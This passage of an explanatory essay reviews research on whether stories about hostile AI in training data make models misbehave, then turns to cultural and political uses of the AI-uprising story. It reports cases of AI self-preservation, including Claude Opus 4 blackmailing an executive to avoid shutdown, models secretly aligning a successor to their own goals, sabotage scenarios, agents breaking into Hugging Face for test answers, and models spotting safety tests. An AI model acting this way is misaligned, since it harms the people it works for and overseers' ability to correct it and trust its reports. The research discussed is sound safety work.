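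The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a scenario based on *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over.

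| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Main questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and mostly survived later training. The bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the main questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. After later training, the model trained on bad examples made misaligned choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that if a model has a clear idea of bad behaviour, it may be easier to train it not to behave that way.

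Timing made a large difference. When the researchers added the misaligned text only in a short final stage of pretraining, misaligned choices rose to more than 73 per cent and were still at 46 per cent after later training. Concentrated bad examples can therefore do lasting damage. But novels and film reviews are normally scattered throughout pretraining, which is closer to the version of the experiment in which the damage disappeared.

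The baseline figure of 45 per cent is also less alarming than it looks, because a model that chose at random would score 50 per cent. A model that always picked the first option would get the same score, since the researchers asked every question in both orders. The baseline model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. If a model chose by position on half the questions and took the misaligned action on a third of the rest, it would score about 42 per cent. Some of the gap between the baseline and the filtered model may therefore reflect guessing.

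It is also unknown how much of that gap is due to fiction, because neither the filter nor the artificial documents were limited to fiction. The filter removed more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text. It blocked documents that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also those that mentioned "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It caught a report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. The artificial documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction passages and film summaries.

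Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction about good machines. They added 5,219 rewritten classics, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and found that these worked much less well than the targeted documents. Much of the text in fiction is scenery and plot, and the targeted documents also resembled the test questions. Since these stories had so little effect on the models, stories about bad machines seem unlikely to have a very large one, though the researchers did not test that.

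### The blackmail tests

The public debate has centred on a different experiment, from 2025, in which Anthropic gave models access to an invented company's e-mail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Opus 4 tries to blackmail the executive about to shut it down after discovering that he is having an affair. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", so the results do not show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

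A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause of the behaviour was a gap in safety training, rather than Anthropic accidentally rewarding it or a side effect of training for other skills. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations with a person, and none of it had included tasks in which the model acts by itself with tools such as e-mail.

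Kutasov and colleagues propose that in this unfamiliar setting the model treats its instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story, then continues as an AI in such a story would. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the scenario called it Claude, and much more often under other names. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude. This result supports the idea that the model was playing a part, but it does not show where it learned that part.

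They then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI calmly handling an ordinary difficult conversation, with narration that explained its reasons. The researchers are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked.

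### What the fall from 65 to 19 per cent leaves open

The improvement shows that text about good AI can reduce blackmail, but not that text about bad AI caused it, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. For example, Anthropic also reduced misbehaviour without using stories about AI. Its researchers trained a model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, averaged over three tests that included blackmail.

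To test directly whether fiction about hostile AI makes models behave worse, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with that fiction in its training data and one without, and give both the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues did not do this, and the small models that Tice and colleagues trained were not capable enough for such a test.

Another possible explanation is that AI systems misbehave because it helps them achieve their goals. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional and real machines both misbehave for this reason. In one version of the test, the model's assigned goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that being shut down "would permanently end that capability", which is the logic of Russell's coffee robot. The model could have learned this reasoning from films, from essays about instrumental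 convergence or from people who cling to their jobs, or it could have worked it out from its goal.

*Teaching Claude Why* says that the model "most likely learned these expectations" from science fiction. Anthropic was less careful on social media. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes its statement that the "original source" was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. That category includes more than fiction, but the headlines narrowed it again. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) at least attributes the claim to Anthropic. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) presents what was "most likely" as settled, and The Next Web's headline says Claude learned to blackmail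 from the stories. None of these headlines mentions the gap in safety training, which Anthropic's researchers considered largely responsible and which the company was responsible for filling.

### Attempts to repeat the effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. It compared three versions of the model. After pretraining, one was trained on about 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training but not safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

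On the original two-choice questions, the three versions ranked as the hypothesis predicts, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In conversation, both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the untouched one on every test, including a version of the blackmail scenario, where the good documents helped more than the bad ones. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned examples did best. OpenAI has no firm explanation but suggests that any text about alignment failures may make them easier for a model to detect and avoid. It calls these results preliminary.

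A larger experiment shows how easily later training can override such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that requires the AI to share out the work fairly, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In tests where fairness and cost conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples were replaced with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also finds that documents can change a model's stated beliefs without preventing the misbehaviour they were meant to prevent.

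These results weaken the case that stories about hostile AI make models behave worse, and also the case for the proposed remedy. If 164 examples can undo the effect of millions of words about a fair charter, later training can probably also undo much of what a model learns from films.

Two other studies point the other way. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, into about a tenth of the documents throughout pretraining. In unfamiliar dilemmas, their larger model chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. The reduction was only about 2 points for a smaller model with less training, so small experiments may underestimate the effect. The effect also depended on later training that used the same assistant character. Reflections added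 only at the end of pretraining did not help with the dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues found that late additions worked well.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about fiction. The researchers trained assistants on stories about human characters, and 100 stories involving sabotage, 1.7 per cent of the training text, were enough to make an assistant give harmful advice to users who became rude, though it remained helpful to everyone else. Fiction can therefore change how a model behaves even when the villain is human, so removing every robot from the training text would still leave villains that could influence it.

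The stories in that experiment were part of a concentrated final stage of training. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks such experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effect of stories scattered across the internet. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* discusses an Anthropic study in which documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks made it cheat more, though fairly simple later training removed most of the effect. The group expects future misbehaviour to come mainly from training that rewards success on hard problems, which can teach a model to treat rules as obstacles. It has an interest in this conclusion, since critics have accused it of making the problem worse with its own scenario. But such training does look like a better explanation than imitation of Skynet for why models broke into Hugging Face in 2026 to get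 the answers to a test.

On balance, text about AI in a model's training data can influence how the model behaves, especially when that text is concentrated and comes late in training. Nobody has measured the effect of existing science fiction on a leading model, but the evidence so far suggests that this effect is small compared with that of later training.

### Should people stop writing warnings?

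A warning about AI helps only if people can read it, but text that people can read online may end up in training data. *AI 2027* has already become material for test questions, and a later model learned to imitate a deceptive AI from Anthropic's transcripts. Someone who believes in self-fulfilling misalignment might conclude that publishing such warnings is irresponsible.

A commenter on Turner's post made a good argument that, if ordinary human writing can make an AI dangerous, somebody has to tell developers so that they can choose their training text more carefully. Silence would be best only if the warnings were the only dangerous human writing, but stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exist. AI Futures Project adds that one more story makes little difference. Turner came to a similar view and added a notice to his post that reads, "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations."

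Developers can filter accounts of hostile AI out of the training data, label them as bad examples, or add examples of AI behaving well. The results so far favour adding good examples. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, this reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did. After later training, a model given both filtering and good examples did about as well as one given only the good examples. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and a model trained only on filtered text may never have seen an example of this. Good training text can therefore describe the dangers that dystopian stories warn about, as long as it also shows an AI choosing well.

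Filtering makes more sense for technical details of how developers test and monitor their models. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some safety tests as tests more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the likely reason was exposure to such tests during training. Alek Westover, who works there, argues that a model trained without details of testing and monitoring would have to work out how to evade security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Another commenter on Turner's post suggested that websites discussing misalignment should block the programs that collect training text, but admitted that no method is foolproof.

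## Whose story is it, and whom does it serve?

Most well-known uprising stories are American or British, and Hollywood has spread them far beyond the English-speaking world. In *Imagining AI*, a collection about how different cultures picture intelligent machines, Cave and Dihal (2023) add that a "disproportionately white, male, US-based elite" shapes much of the technology itself. The story may therefore express the fears of one part of the world. Critics also suspect it has lasted because it is useful to the people who build AI.

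### A fearful West and a friendly Japan?

Writers often contrast Western fear of robots with Japanese affection for them. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) traces the fear to a Western habit of defining people by contrast with other things, most recently machines. It links the Japanese attitude to Shinto, a religion in which spirits can inhabit objects. The best-known Japanese robots fit this account. Astro Boy, for example, whom the comic artist Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s, is a brave child who protects people.

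But Japan has known the uprising story for about as long as America has. A Tokyo theatre staged Čapek's *R.U.R.* in 1924, and in one of Tezuka's own stories from the 1960s, mistreated robots revolt and try to found a state. In the 1950s comic *Tetsujin 28-go*, a giant robot obeys whoever holds its remote control, including criminals.

The survey evidence for this contrast is mixed. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, about half of whom they found through online communities for Sony's robot dog Aibo. The Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. But in a 2023 Ipsos poll, only 23 per cent of people in Japan said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 69 per cent in Australia. The surveys asked different people about different things, and someone who isn't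 nervous about a product may not feel affection for it.

The idea of a robot-loving Japan is also useful to people in Japan. Šabanović (2014) interviewed and observed Japanese robotics researchers, and describes how they link machines such as the seal-like robot PARO to traditional crafts and values to make the machines more acceptable. A 2026 conference paper, *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics*, argues that histories which credit Japan's success to a cultural sympathy for non-human beings "were constructed to serve conservative rhetoric". Culture can still affect design, but this is a much smaller claim than saying that one civilisation fears robots and another loves them. White and Katsuno (2022) point out in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* that developers build their assumptions about what emotions are into software.

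*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, an eight-country survey by Google and Ipsos, shows that dividing countries into East and West works badly, although it left out Japan and China. In July 2019, 10,005 people described the feelings that came to mind when they heard "artificial intelligence", and coders sorted the answers into groups that could overlap. The last column of the table covers only people who had heard of AI.

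| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful | Futuristic | Expected AI to be mostly good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 9% | 22% | 18% |
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% | 19% | 21% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% | 38% | 23% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% | 34% | 38% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% | 24% | 51% |
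| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% | 19% | 37% |

South Koreans were much less worried than Americans but also the least excited of all, and 61 per cent of them expected AI to weaken personal relationships. Hope was most common in the three poorer countries, which otherwise differ widely. The samples may explain part of the gap in hope between richer and poorer countries. The Indian respondents were 30 years old on average and 70 per cent male, while the Americans averaged 44 and were evenly split between men and women.

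The survey is also a poor measure of fear of an uprising. The coders counted privacy and job loss as worries, but put mentions of Skynet under "futuristic". Some people outside the English-speaking world do share the fear, including a Brazilian who worried that an AI might "become too autonomous and turn against us".

China has its own old story about a troublesome machine. In the *Liezi*, a classic Taoist text, an engineer shows King Mu a mechanical performer, which winks at the king's concubines. The furious king wants to execute the engineer, who takes the performer apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. The king blames the engineer and never suspects the machine of seeking power.

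Chinese policy today treats AI mainly as a tool for economic modernisation and social stability, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev. But Chinese scientists have also warned of disaster. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* about extreme risks from AI with Yoshua Bengio and others. So people outside the West also worry about losing control of AI, even though the familiar film plot is largely Western.

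### Slaves, workers and scientists

The Western fear may repeat an older one. Oxford Political Review argues that oppressed robots make Western audiences afraid of being overthrown, "just like slave revolts did in the past". People have openly compared slaves to artificial beings. In 1824 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, warned Parliament against suddenly freeing the slaves of the West Indies. He likened a freed slave to the creature in *Frankenstein*, with a man's strength and an infant's reason. In 1957 the American magazine *Mechanix Illustrated* told its readers they would own robot "slaves" by 1965. *R.U.R.* also makes good sense as a play about workers.

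It is harder to show that the memory of slavery causes the fear today. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, 23 years after the United States, and Korea did so in 1894, yet in the 2019 survey people in both countries were less worried about AI than Americans were. This comparison can't settle the matter, but a history of slavery is evidently not enough to produce the fear. Even if slaveholders' fears inspired the story, it could be right about machines for unrelated reasons.

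Race may also affect what the machines look like. In "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that films, stock photographs and product designs usually show intelligent machines as white because white people associate intelligence and power with themselves. This fits awkwardly with the slave-revolt reading, under which we would expect the rebels to look like the people who were enslaved. In *Blade Runner* (1982), for example, white actors play the escaped artificial slaves. Cave and Dihal suggest that white audiences can imagine being overtaken only by superior versions of themselves. This is possible, but they support it mainly with examples.

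Some experimental evidence suggests that people see race in robots. In 2018 Bartneck and colleagues adapted a test in which participants must quickly "shoot" armed figures and spare unarmed ones. Participants shot armed black figures faster than armed white ones, whether the figures were people or robots coloured to match. When the researchers asked about the robots' race, only about one person in ten said the question did not apply. The bias disappeared in a later experiment that added robots of a third colour, so the effect may be weak.

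In the Cambridge study of influential films, only nine of the 116 AI scientists and engineers (8 per cent) were women. The first woman to create an AI in these films was Frau Farbissina, whose robots in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers* have guns in their breasts. In 2018 the World Economic Forum estimated that women made up 22 per cent of real AI professionals, so the films exaggerate a real imbalance. The researchers fear that this puts women off the field, though the count is not evidence of that. The films do treat men's ambitions as the norm.

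### Does the story sell AI?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it. When the head of an AI company says the technology could end humanity, he implies his product is extraordinarily powerful. If he adds that somebody will build it anyway, he also has an argument for building it first. O'Sullivan thinks this makes executives look like humanity's "reluctant guardians", who need huge investment and little regulation.

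The claim about investment is plausible. If investors see a 1 per cent chance that a company will own a machine worth $50 trillion, that chance is worth $500 billion, the same value that some estimates cited by O'Sullivan give to all of OpenAI. A warning that the machine may be uncontrollable makes it sound more powerful but also invites regulation, which could reduce the company's value. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

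The claim that frightening stories raise the value of AI companies is conjecture on present evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of doom, since it would have increased both investment and worry. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products.

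There is better evidence that companies ignore their own warnings when it suits them. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the American Senate to license powerful AI models. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety measures for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. O'Sullivan cites the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days.

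SB 1047 is also evidence against part of O'Sullivan's case. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war, helped draft the bill. If talk of extinction were simply a way to avoid regulation, one of its leading advocates would probably not have helped write a bill that OpenAI opposed.

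Bareis and colleagues make a narrower, better-supported criticism. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, money or institutions that a runaway system would depend on. Only one examined the interests of large technology companies. The review left out books, blogs and think-tank reports, where much of the debate takes place. Even so, the findings suggest that many researchers treat AI as if it developed by itself, though not that they work on a company's behalf.

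Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, similarly complains that Russell and Tegmark write as if all human interests were compatible, although an AI that serves its owner may harm others. Both writers acknowledge such conflicts but give little attention to existing inequalities of power. Grba is less fair to Bostrom, presenting his argument as if it assumed that evolution makes intelligent beings want to dominate. Bostrom's argument rests on instrumental convergence, which requires no such desire.

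### Who benefits from inevitability?

O'Sullivan also accuses technology leaders of creating a false sense that AI is inevitable. When they say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". Barkett found that the essays by Altman and Amodei do make the technology look inevitable. It is unclear whether such language makes the public passive. Many Britons feel that they cannot influence AI, but no study has traced that feeling to what executives say.

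The uprising story can also help people who want no regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects technology to solve every material problem. They note that the manifesto associates critics with Luddites and communists, and their concerns with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. A film villain is easy to ridicule, and people who are worried about something else, such as inequality, are then ridiculed too.

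Official plans in China, Brazil and Russia are another reason to doubt that the story makes AI seem inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the plans in all three countries treat AI as necessary for national strength or prosperity, and that existential threats play little part in them. They say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

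### The Terminator in court

In April 2026 Elon Musk used the story in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found as a non-profit in 2015. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its mission by turning the organisation into a profitable business, and sought more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury in Oakland that AI "could kill us all". He said that "we don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome" and that he hoped for a future like *Star Trek*.

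Musk said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The danger of AI was part of his legal argument because it explained why he thought a charity should develop the technology. But Musk also owned a rival for-profit company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle.

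The story did not help Musk much. SFist (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told him to stop dwelling on threats to humanity, saying of the jury, "They got it. It's enough." Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes how he also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal.

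Musk's testimony is good evidence that people with money at stake use the uprising story, but weaker evidence that the story serves the AI industry as a whole, because he was using it against the industry's most famous company.

Many others who tell the story have no such stake. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside company executives. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google that year to criticise the technology freely. These people may have other interests, though. Donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, have paid for much research on AI safety, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says that Google DeepMind's ethics unit helped to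 fund the research on AI stories behind *Imagining AI*.

If someone benefits from making a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A company that sells flood insurance benefits from flood warnings, but the warnings may still be correct. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were real, regardless of how they affected anyone's reputation or share price.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

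The most common criticism is that stories about future catastrophe distract from harm that AI does now. O'Sullivan mentions Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their breaks, and content moderators who watch violent videos so that AI systems can learn to filter them. In 2023 the journal *Nature* called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) shared the worry. One said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's "wonderful stories" make future dangers easy to talk about, but that this does not mean those dangers are the greatest risk.

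*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues in reply to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss catastrophe, but it does not show whether the discussion crowds out other problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All three ran in the United States, and the second also ran in Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter.

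The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
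| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm. Only the −0.42 result suggests that the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

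These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about doom makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the article's title slightly overstates them, since the results for immediate harms were mixed. Reading a few headlines is also a weak substitute for years of films and news, and people who rate each danger separately can call all of them serious without choosing between them.

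Governments do have to choose between working on present harms and studying runaway AI, and the experiments provide little evidence about those choices. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff working on fraud and discrimination. Moving 30 of them to study runaway AI would leave 70 working on present harms, while hiring 30 new people for it would leave all 100. An opinion survey could produce the same results in both cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

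Government actions support neither side completely. O'Sullivan correctly says that President Biden's 2023 order placed its strongest duties on the most powerful models, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that it also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several laws against deepfakes. Britain is a better example for the critics. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Even so, the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse, which are existing harms.

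The two sides also want some of the same policies. O'Sullivan suggests requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Russell and Tegmark, whose warnings are the kind O'Sullivan criticises, have asked for much the same.
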